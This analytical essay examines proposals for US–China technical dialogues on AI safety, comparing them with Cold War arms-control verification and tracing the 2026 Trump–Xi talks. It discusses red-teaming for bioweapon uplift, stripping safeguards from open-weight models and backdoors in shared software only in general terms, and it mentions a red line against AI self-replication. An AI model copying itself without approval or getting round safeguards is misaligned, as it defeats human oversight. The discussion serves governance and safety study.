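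Each side would bring its own assessment of a short list of risks. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest three to start with: models that help people hack; models that help people make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and models so unreliable that their mistakes could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. The third risk, which was not in the op-ed, does not depend on a criminal or terrorist. An engineer at a power company could accidentally cause such a catastrophe by trusting defective code.

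The experts would then compare how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them, including through alignment and control techniques. Each government would decide at home what, if anything, to do with what it had learned, and the experts would update each other at the next meeting. The two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

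The July article excludes three subjects:

- **Export controls.** MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out in both directions. China should not use the talks to loosen the controls, and the United States should not use them to hold back Chinese models, which is what the controls are for.
- **Pressure over open-weight models.** The experts could discuss how to make such models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem. But Beijing would see a demand to restrict them as a way of hobbling its industry, and Washington itself encourages American companies to publish open models.
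- **Chinese access to American models.** Access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves against hackers, but the subject had become "politically radioactive" in Washington, in a phrase they borrow from the industry analyst Paul Triolo.

### Parallel action

MacCarthy and Schonander take their guiding idea from Sheehan, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" and explained it at length on July 23. Under this approach, each country takes precautions because it believes they serve its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them.

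Talks could still affect those decisions. Each side could learn better ways to find and reduce dangers. Each could also learn what precautions the other takes, which, as with the early Brookings–Tsinghua memos, gives it less reason to skip its own.

Negotiation can give a government a reason to delay a precaution until the other side offers something in return. Parallel action removes that reason, and also the need for verification, since neither side has promised anything. Sheehan adds that AI safety is too complex, and changes too fast, for a country to do it well as a reluctant concession.

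He does not ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them. But he thinks a long technical conversation often reveals whether people have really worked on a problem. That is evidence of competence rather than good intentions, and the Americans would have to combine it with their own judgment of China's interests.

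Knight and Singer describe a similar case from 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government first hailed the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. China later outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes and set up a national ethics committee, and many of its rules now match European and North American ones, at least on paper. It did this without a treaty. However, it acted after a public scandal rather than a quiet exchange between experts, and it probably gave up less by restricting gene editing than it would by restraining its AI companies.

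Parallel action suits precautions that a country would want even if it were the only one taking them, such as refusing to help a terrorist. Delaying a powerful model by several months is different, because a country that waits alone may fall behind. Both countries might prefer a joint delay, but neither would start one by itself. Greater awareness could also backfire, because American officials might become more anxious to stay ahead if they learned that Chinese laboratories test as little as Sheehan believes. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and treats any binding agreements as a bonus.

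### An exchange on biological weapons

The op-ed gives the example of an exchange on red teaming for biological or chemical weapons. If the experts wanted to know whether a model would help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, they couldn't find out by counting how often it refuses such requests.

Knight and Singer propose comparing methods for a more realistic test, which they call a wet-lab proxy study. Researchers with different levels of experience carry out a harmless experiment that stands in for a dangerous one. They work in a secure laboratory, some with a model and some with only the published literature. If those with the model work faster or more accurately, the model is giving them real help.

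At the meeting, each side could learn from the other. The Americans could explain how they choose the participants, secure the laboratory and pick a harmless substitute. The Chinese could describe their own tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

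Neither side would reveal how its testers got a model to cooperate or which biological facts made its advice useful. After the exchange, a Chinese laboratory could run the study on its next model and decide not to publish the weights, without having to tell Washington the result. The exchange would then have succeeded by the standard of the July article.

Knight and Singer's rule is to share methods of looking for dangers but not the results. The table applies that rule to four subjects, with some additions from the technical literature.

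| Subject | What experts could share | What each side should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Comparison groups, laboratory security, general ways to automate red teaming | Prompts and techniques that draw out a model's full ability |
| Risk categories | Definitions of severe misuse, broad thresholds for concern | The biological or chemical knowledge that makes an answer dangerous |
| Incident reports | A common format, types of incident, levels of severity | Unrepaired flaws and details of the systems attacked |
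| Safeguards | General approaches to content filters and limits on use | Methods that depend on a model's inner workings |

The rule is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Experts who discuss which harmless experiment best represents a dangerous one may reveal which step in making a pathogen they consider the most difficult. Withholding techniques is also risky, because a laboratory that copies a good test but prompts its model badly may conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

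*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks of such cooperation. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and research on verification easier areas for cooperation than testing, because techniques that are useful for testing can also improve products. One of their examples is telling a model to "think step by step", which made it much better at many tasks. A precise score for a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for someone who wants a model to have that skill.

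Singer co-wrote the paper, yet in May he recommended starting with testing. The two positions are compatible if the talks cover only how tests are structured, which is close to what Bucknall and colleagues mean by a protocol. RAND is more cautious and suggests it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether and discuss risk management and incident reporting. Americans might learn more from that discussion, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

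Sheehan's rule of thumb for borderline cases is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate such percentages in advance, so the officials preparing for a meeting would have to rely on judgment.

Chan's plan to share the prompts of people who have tried to misuse models is riskier by these standards. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published by Brookings, Hass and Chan also discuss sharing the models' outputs. Sharing prompts and outputs would help companies recognise an attacker's methods. But a prompt that worked for a criminal may also work for a government, and an output about pathogens could contain the knowledge that Knight and Singer want to protect. The two sides could still share descriptions of the attackers' behaviour,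 or failed attempts.

### Where the two countries already agree

The experts need some agreement on what counts as a danger before they discuss methods. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages, coded 430 passages by subject, and rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

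They found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how a system works, which supports adding reliability to the July list. Overlap on dangerous capabilities, which include help with hacking and weapons, was moderate overall. Agreement was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the Chinese documents mentioned them less often. TC260 added AI-made chemical or biological weapons to a draft standard in 2024, then removed them. One Chinese testing body classed hazardous chemicals as a "content security" problem, alongside gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.

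That difference matters for the biology example. A Chinese tester checking for forbidden content wants to know whether the model said something it shouldn't have, while an American checking for added danger wants to know whether the answer would have helped anyone. Two delegations could agree that red teaming for weapons is important and then describe tests that measure different things. A dialogue without negotiation could clear up this kind of misunderstanding.

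Adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, also had moderate overlap. Both governments required it, but the American rules concentrated on the most powerful models, while the Chinese rules applied to AI systems of all kinds. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security and ways to keep these capabilities from non-state actors, and leave reliability and ordinary product safety to international standards bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander put both kinds of subject into one dialogue, which gives the experts an easy topic to start with but might distract them from the harder ones.

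The study is a weaker guide to 2026 because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American evidence comes from an executive order by President Biden that Trump later rescinded. China's TC260 has since put biological and chemical weapons back into its guidance. The official basis for overlap on those weapons may therefore have grown in China and shrunk in the United States. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that the subjects on which two countries agree aren't necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

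Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks to score twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about almost every topic. Weapons risks, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk scored highest on the two measures combined. The sample was small and Kimmel found most of it through personal contacts, but the result fits the op-ed's choice of topics quite well. It also suggests that MacCarthy and Schonander overlooked a promising topic, the joint repair of open-source software.

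### More ambitious designs

MacCarthy and Schonander contrast their plan with two others. They present Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, as wanting the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain both countries. This is misleading, because McGuire wants an agreement eventually but says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Trump should not seek one in Beijing. The phrases MacCarthy and Schonander quote about constraints come from passages about why the 2024 nuclear statement is no template for harder agreements and what China might accept in quite different circumstances.

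McGuire wants to bring those circumstances about. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and thinks much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. Until then, he considers any agreement impossible to verify and wants a dialogue that sticks to safety and leaves out export controls. For the near future, he wants much the same dialogue as MacCarthy and Schonander.

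They disagree mainly about what pressure would achieve. Kimmel observes that China has responded to its inferiority in nuclear weapons by racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind, and sees this as the closer parallel to AI. If that is right, a wider gap in AI would make an agreement less likely. McGuire's plan is also slow, and by September open-weight models had already given the public much of Mythos's ability to build exploits.

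Triolo wants the two governments to create a crisis management mechanism and agree on red lines, meaning things that neither side would do or allow. As MacCarthy and Schonander quote him, the red lines would cover AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by non-state actors. They reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase, and that red lines should wait until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

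The two plans differ less on crises than on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts contact each other in an emergency, and in May they endorsed Chan's call for official channels of communication. Triolo's mechanism would mainly make this more formal, and in September the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel. Red lines on non-state actors might be feasible too, since neither government gains from terrorism. Scientists from China and the West had already agreed on some red lines at an unofficial meeting in Beijing, including one against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on limits to their own hacking.

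*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a design between these. It calls for shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and a joint review afterwards. Officials would work alongside people from industry, with subgroups for military and civilian matters. This would give the experts real cases to discuss, which may be more useful than comparing methods in the abstract. But the parties would have to negotiate the procedures, and a government might hesitate to report an incident that embarrassed it or one of its companies.

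The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted far more from the leaders' September meeting. It argued that methods of controlling AI needed time to catch up with the technology, and that the two countries could create that time together. Parallel action is least able to deliver this kind of benefit, because each country would want to know that the other was slowing down too.

### The sceptics

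Some people doubt that talks without commitments would change anything. McGuire thinks a dialogue could build relationships but would not alter Beijing's priorities, which he says come from fear of falling behind rather than worry about non-state actors. Kimmel reports that critics suspect both governments may want to talk and do nothing, because a meeting makes them look responsible and delays binding rules. A column in Townhall (2026), a conservative website, blamed the failure in Geneva on a lack of American leverage and argued that the United States now had some.

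Commitments can also be empty. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. A technical exchange at least gives the participants something they can use without the other side's cooperation. The sceptics still have a fair point, because the exchange will only work if the experts have influence at home. It will have failed if a Chinese official learns a better test and no Chinese laboratory adopts it.

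Others fear that the talks would leak knowledge. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner, expected intellectual property theft, and would be "very wary" of such a channel. RAND's commentary explains how even honest cooperation could help a rival. Safety research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, and a country with more dependable AI may use it in more of its weapons.

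These dangers are why the exchange should stay general, and Sheehan would make it more general still if officials thought a topic too risky. Refusing to talk would not stop theft, since the chip smuggling and illicit copying of American models that McGuire himself describes don't require a dialogue. The worry about better brakes is harder to answer, because any improvement in safety could have that effect, including one that Chinese researchers made on their own.

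The objection with the most history behind it is that Beijing would use the talks to fight export controls. McGuire thinks China sees safety dialogues mainly as a way to get American technology. Chan expected Xi to seek a limit on how far Washington would push its restrictions. Sheehan responds that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. Kimmel would leave the controls to the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them.

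That separation would be easier if different people ran the two conversations. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, criticizes the administration for putting Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of the AI talks. It argues that the Treasury is suited to tariffs and currencies but has "no business" setting technical norms for AI, and that finance officials may be tempted to produce formal commitments for a summit. Chinese negotiators might also find it natural to raise chips with a department that deals with them on trade.

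The final claim is that American policymakers don't want talks with China at all. Blumenthal's comment supports it, as does Aalok Mehta's remark in May that almost none of them favoured formal discussions on AI governance. But much of the opposition is to agreements rather than talks. The R Street Institute welcomes talks and voluntary norms, but objects to binding limits that the United States would honour and China might not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attack arms control, which MacCarthy and Schonander rule out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that diplomacy need not mean accommodation, because it gives a government a way to deliver firm messages (CNAS (2026)). Kelly and colleagues told their Chinese hosts that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession".

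The president can open a dialogue without much support in Congress, as Trump did, but officials need time and authority to prepare if it is to continue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Washington had issued no formal statement to match Beijing's announcement of the dialogue, and the many agencies involved have overlapping responsibilities. The Asia Society thinks this may limit the talks before mistrust does. China was not obviously better prepared, since Tsinghua CISS noted that Beijing had called for substantive technical engagement but had not published a clear agenda or specific objectives.

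### What the authors want in the end

MacCarthy and Schonander are inconsistent about how much the dialogue should produce. In May they agreed with Chan that it should lead to nonbinding safety guidelines. Chan's version would include shared definitions of high-risk uses, guardrails to stop models from helping with hacking and weapons, and baseline restrictions on what models may do. In July they wrote that the parties should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". Common guidelines on how models should behave are shared norms in the ordinary sense, and in the July article they don't explain the change.

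The July article allows for "mutual understandings" like the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. Perhaps MacCarthy and Schonander mean that norms may emerge from the talks but should not be the goal. That would be reasonable, because a delegation told to bring back an agreed text will spend its time on wording. It would also mean that the guidelines they endorsed in May belong to a later stage.

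Writing alone, MacCarthy (2026) goes much further in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, also published on July 14. He proposes safety certification for all AI models, including Chinese open-weight ones. A neutral technical body would set standards for hacking, bioweapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model before release and certify those that passed. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, to host foreign open models only if they are certified. China might create a similar system or rely on the American one.

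MacCarthy wants to prevent the United States and China from banning each other's models. He thinks they are moving toward such bans, which would be expensive for American companies. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Certification would let safe Chinese models stay on the American market.

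He describes the dialogue as a first step toward this system, through exchanges of information with no expectation of an agreement "at this stage". That can be reconciled with the joint article, because certification would be an American law that also applied to American models. It would therefore count as parallel action, and the talks themselves would involve no negotiation. But MacCarthy and Schonander had just warned against using the talks to press China over open models, and had said that any wider forum growing out of them should stay "rigidly non-regulatory". A Chinese official who read both articles that day could reasonably suspect that anything Chinese experts said about testing would help Washington decide which Chinese models to keep out.

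Certification would also face the usual problem with open-weight models, because a certificate covers the model that auditors tested, not the copies that users alter. Sites outside American jurisdiction could still offer uncertified models. Auditors could partly address these problems by testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Chinese and American experts could usefully compare methods for such tests, provided they kept the most effective techniques to themselves.

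## Whether the Cold War comparison holds

MacCarthy and Schonander cite cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can share technical methods. They write that the two countries collaborated on satellite monitoring methods, on-site inspection techniques and exchanges of data about missile systems, so it "should be possible" for the United States and China to exchange the best ways of red teaming AI models. They admit that the cases are "not completely analogous" but don't explain how they differ. Their July article, which rejects arms control as a model for the dialogue, doesn't repeat the comparison.

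All three examples come from arms control. Each let one country check that the other was keeping a promise about weapons.

### Satellites

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. It allowed each side two sites with no more than 100 launchers apiece (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972), and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side would check the other's compliance using the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", meaning its own surveillance equipment, such as reconnaissance satellites (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it. An interim agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same month, contained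 the same promises (reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

Under the treaty, the two countries cooperated by leaving each other's satellites alone and by agreeing on limits that satellites could check, since launchers and large radars are visible from above. Neither country had to tell the other how its satellites worked, so it is generous to call this collaboration on "satellite monitoring methods."

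The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could discuss ambiguous situations and volunteer information to reassure the other side. The commission looks closer than satellite monitoring to the dialogue MacCarthy and Schonander want, although its officials were discussing a treaty that already existed.

AI already has a rough equivalent of national technical means. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Chinese cooperation because the weights were public. But this access is lopsided, because Chinese testers can't download Mythos or the other leading American models.

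### Inspections and data exchange

The other two examples fit the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) contains the treaty's text and history.

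The two governments began by exchanging lists of every missile, launcher and support facility that the treaty covered, with locations and technical characteristics. They updated the lists every six months. They also had to give at least 30 days' notice before destroying missiles, and report any missile movement within 48 hours after it was completed.

To check the lists, inspectors first counted what was at the declared sites. They then watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. Each side had 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. Each could also watch the gates of one factory in the other's country around the clock, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, inspectors made more than 230 visits in the first year.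 By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Some of this work did require experts to agree on a technique. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to operations. A joint commission settled what equipment inspectors could use and how. This is a good example of rivals solving a technical problem together, but they needed the detector only because the SS-20 was banned.

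### The Joint Verification Experiment

The op-ed doesn't mention the Cold War episode that would have helped it most, the dispute over verifying a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty remained unratified for years because the two countries could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported in December 1987 that successive American presidents had maintained that measurements from a distance could not show for certain whether a Soviet test was over the limit. The United States insisted on a method called CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. The Americans argued that this was more accurate, but it required letting foreigners onto a nuclear test site.

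Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two governments decided to try the methods out instead of arguing further about which was better. Each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on September 14.

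The experiment served a US negotiating aim. On the day of the second test, the White House declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment still broke the deadlock, and the treaty was ready for ratification in 1990.

The participants placed more value on the contact between scientists. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and was certain that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet weapons scientist, thought the experiment was the key to all later collaboration between the laboratories. Both men enjoyed the work and were proud of it, which may have affected how they remembered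 it. Still, Russians and Americans agree that cooperation between their weapons scientists began with the experiment.

This supports MacCarthy and Schonander's hope that technical contact can build trust, and it is much closer to what they propose. Experts compared methods of measurement, and both governments learned more about how well the methods worked. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, and there was no comparable thaw between Washington and Beijing in 2026.

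### Missiles and models

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually object that nobody can inspect AI as inspectors once inspected missiles. A missile is a large object in one place, but someone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them without the physical obstacles that protect uranium, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, although the largest models can reach terabytes, which may make a theft somewhat easier to notice. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at a data centre would find no such physical trace to tell a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

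Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Baker argues that with enough preparation the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before. This would involve monitoring the specialised chips that AI needs, because they are physical and few companies make them. The parallel with uranium is imperfect, since chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect at a border. It also fails once a developer has published a model, which Hatz notes has no direct nuclear equivalent.

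These objections would matter a great deal if the op-ed proposed a treaty, but it doesn't.

The absence of a treaty causes a different problem for the comparison. Arms control gave the Cold War experts a purpose and a way to tell when they had succeeded. Scientists flew to Semipalatinsk because their governments wanted to settle whether a specific limit was enforceable. Experts in an AI dialogue would have to find their own purpose, and they could compare methods for years without anyone being able to say whether the dialogue had worked. MacCarthy and Schonander can't use these cases to show that rivals will exchange technical knowledge with nothing to negotiate, because in each case negotiations had already begun.

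Red-teaming findings are also harder to separate from the danger they describe than Cold War missile counts were. If the Soviet Union told the United States how many SS-20s stood at a certain base, the Americans learned something useful for military planning but nothing about how to build an SS-20. A tester who gets a model to give instructions for a pathogen has found a method that a terrorist could also use.

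Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification than on evaluation, partly because of the information each requires. Verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made, so the parties can restrict it to information they all have. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries fly over each other's territory with cameras whose resolution everyone has agreed on in advance. But an evaluation uncovers things about a system that people didn't know, and may need sensitive knowledge to do so. The op-ed applies precedents from verification to evaluation.

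The targets also differ, since the treaties of 1972 and 1987 restrained the two governments that signed them, while MacCarthy and Schonander worry about criminals and terrorists. A better Cold War parallel on this point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. MacCarthy and Schonander could reply that they want the dialogue to produce that understanding.

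### Locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals have also helped each other make weapons safer without limiting them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone with authority unlocks it. The United States had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could not fire was safer for Americans too.

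This example is closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind than anything in the op-ed. The Americans did not ask the Soviet Union to give up weapons in return or to let inspectors check that it had installed the locks. The danger was unauthorised use, not a deliberate attack by the other government. The help was closer to a gift than an exchange, which suggests that a country with better safety methods may gain by sharing some of them even if it learns little in return.

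*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when such help succeeds. Its cases include both successes and failures, among them American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises it, the outcome depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

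Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, say that an early lock was simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. More complex safety technology is harder to share in a briefing. Engineers from the two countries have to work together closely, which requires a high degree of trust because each side risks revealing secrets.

Ding's explanation fits the dates well. The United States could share the early locks in some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War because it required little trust. Scientists from the weapons laboratories did not visit each other's test sites until a quarter of a century later, when relations had improved. But those scientists had never worked together before 1988, and they came to trust each other by carrying out the experiment. A narrow task with agreed rules may create some of the trust that a more ambitious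 one needs.

The record with China is less encouraging. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time of the 1988 experiment, gives a first-hand account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker (2026)). He describes China as a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States as the leader in every field, eager to resume the scientific ties that the revolution of 1949 had cut. After the opening of the 1970s, the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. In 2016 they opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI (2026)), an American non-profit that helped to host an unofficial meeting at the centre in July 2026.

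Few common interests between governments are clearer than keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, but that interest wasn't enough to keep the official channel open. An AI dialogue based on the same kind of interest could end the same way. IAPS is more hopeful and cites a US–China precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. It concludes that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and each see some practical or strategic value in them.

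### What Ding's findings imply for AI

Ding intended his cases to inform cooperation on AI safety, and they suggest that AI safety experts should begin with what they can explain easily. The outline of the wet-lab study that Knight and Singer propose is like the early lock, because an American could describe it to a Chinese colleague in an afternoon without revealing anything about pathogens. The techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities are more like the later technology, because people learn them by working on particular models and can use them for other purposes.

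This creates a problem for the op-ed, because the methods that are safest to share least need a meeting. The United States could simply publish them. A dialogue would have to offer something more, such as the chance to ask questions, correct misunderstandings and find out whether the other side has used the method. Sheehan's point about judging competence in a long technical conversation is relevant here, because the United States would learn nothing about its readers by publishing a document.

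American and Chinese AI researchers already have better ties than American and Soviet weapons scientists had in 1987. Bucknall and colleagues report that Americans and Chinese write more research papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of Americans publishing on AI safety. But these ties are mostly academic. The American and Soviet governments owned the secrets their scientists were protecting, whereas American officials today can't explain Anthropic's best tests to China unless Anthropic tells them how the tests work and agrees to the disclosure.

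The recipient's motives matter too. The Soviet leadership had a strong reason to install a lock that kept its own officers from firing without permission. A Chinese AI company has less reason to adopt a safeguard that irritates its customers or delays a release, so Beijing might have to require it. Ding also considers whether proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" are feasible. Such a lock could work on a model that stays on the developer's servers, but the person it is meant to stop can remove it from an open-weight model.

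### The part of the analogy that survives

The Cold War record shows that technical experts from hostile governments can do useful work together on a narrow question that both governments want answered. The locks show that one rival can pass a simple safety idea to another without a treaty. Neither case supports sharing red teaming methods in full, and MacCarthy and Schonander's own three examples give even less support to talks without negotiation.

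The 1988 experiment also suggests a more specific exercise than the op-ed's exchange of "best ways" to red team. American and Chinese testers could each test the same open-weight model with their own methods and compare scores. Both can download the model, so neither would have to share anything secret. They could start with a harmless skill, or with an old model whose dangerous abilities are well known, and keep their most effective prompts to themselves. If one side found a model safe and the other found it dangerous, they would have a definite disagreement to explain, and might discover that their tests measured different things. The two governments would need a small negotiation to settle the model and the rules, but they would not have to agree on what to do about the result.

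## What the two governments did from May to December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold a standing dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They have published only a few sentences about either, and their accounts often differ.

### The Beijing summit

On May 10, before Trump left for the May 14–15 summit, a senior official told reporters that the White House was looking for a way to communicate with Beijing about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But the White House's official account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists new boards of trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion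 a year in farm exports.

Americans learned about the AI talks from television interviews. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes them. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He wanted some, but thought they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other".

Treasury Secretary Bessent was more definite on CNBC. He called Mythos a "step function jump" and said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models from non-state actors. According to AI Safety in China, he counted the planned talks on AI protocols among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

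China confirmed the dialogue on May 19, after the first summit. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start talks between their governments. He did not describe the scope or purpose of the talks or repeat Bessent's point about non-state actors. Bessent had explained their purpose, but not in a formal announcement.

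Bessent's purpose is close to the op-ed's, since MacCarthy and Schonander also worry mainly about non-state actors, but it is more ambitious. They want experts to understand the danger better, whereas he wanted to keep the models from such actors. Nobody can do that once a developer has published the weights, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the two governments took Bessent's aim literally, they would have to discuss limits on open release. Beijing would probably resist this, and MacCarthy and Schonander advised both governments in July to leave the subject alone.

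### The wait until September

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but China never confirmed that timetable and they took about four months to begin. In July, Reuters reported that the two sides planned to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the US delegation. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the industry analyst Paul Triolo expected little from a first meeting but thought the delegations might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

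During the wait, Bessent criticized Chinese AI companies. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he said in an interview that the government was finding traces of American models in many Chinese ones, and that it could impose sanctions on foreign developers that stole from American companies (Asianet Newsable, *Bessent Says Trump Administration Will Scrutinize Open Source AI Models*). On September 8 he warned that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter". The same day, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government might have known about it (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

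Bessent, who headed the American delegation, was considering sanctions on companies like Moonshot, and a Chinese official preparing to discuss how Moonshot tests its models would have known that. The United States could threaten Chinese companies and still talk to the Chinese government about terrorists, but Bessent was not a neutral convenor of technical experts.

### The first talks

The two sides met in New York on Sunday, September 20, to discuss trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The Chinese account, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions in its last sentence that they also held dialogues on AI, but does not report what anyone said.

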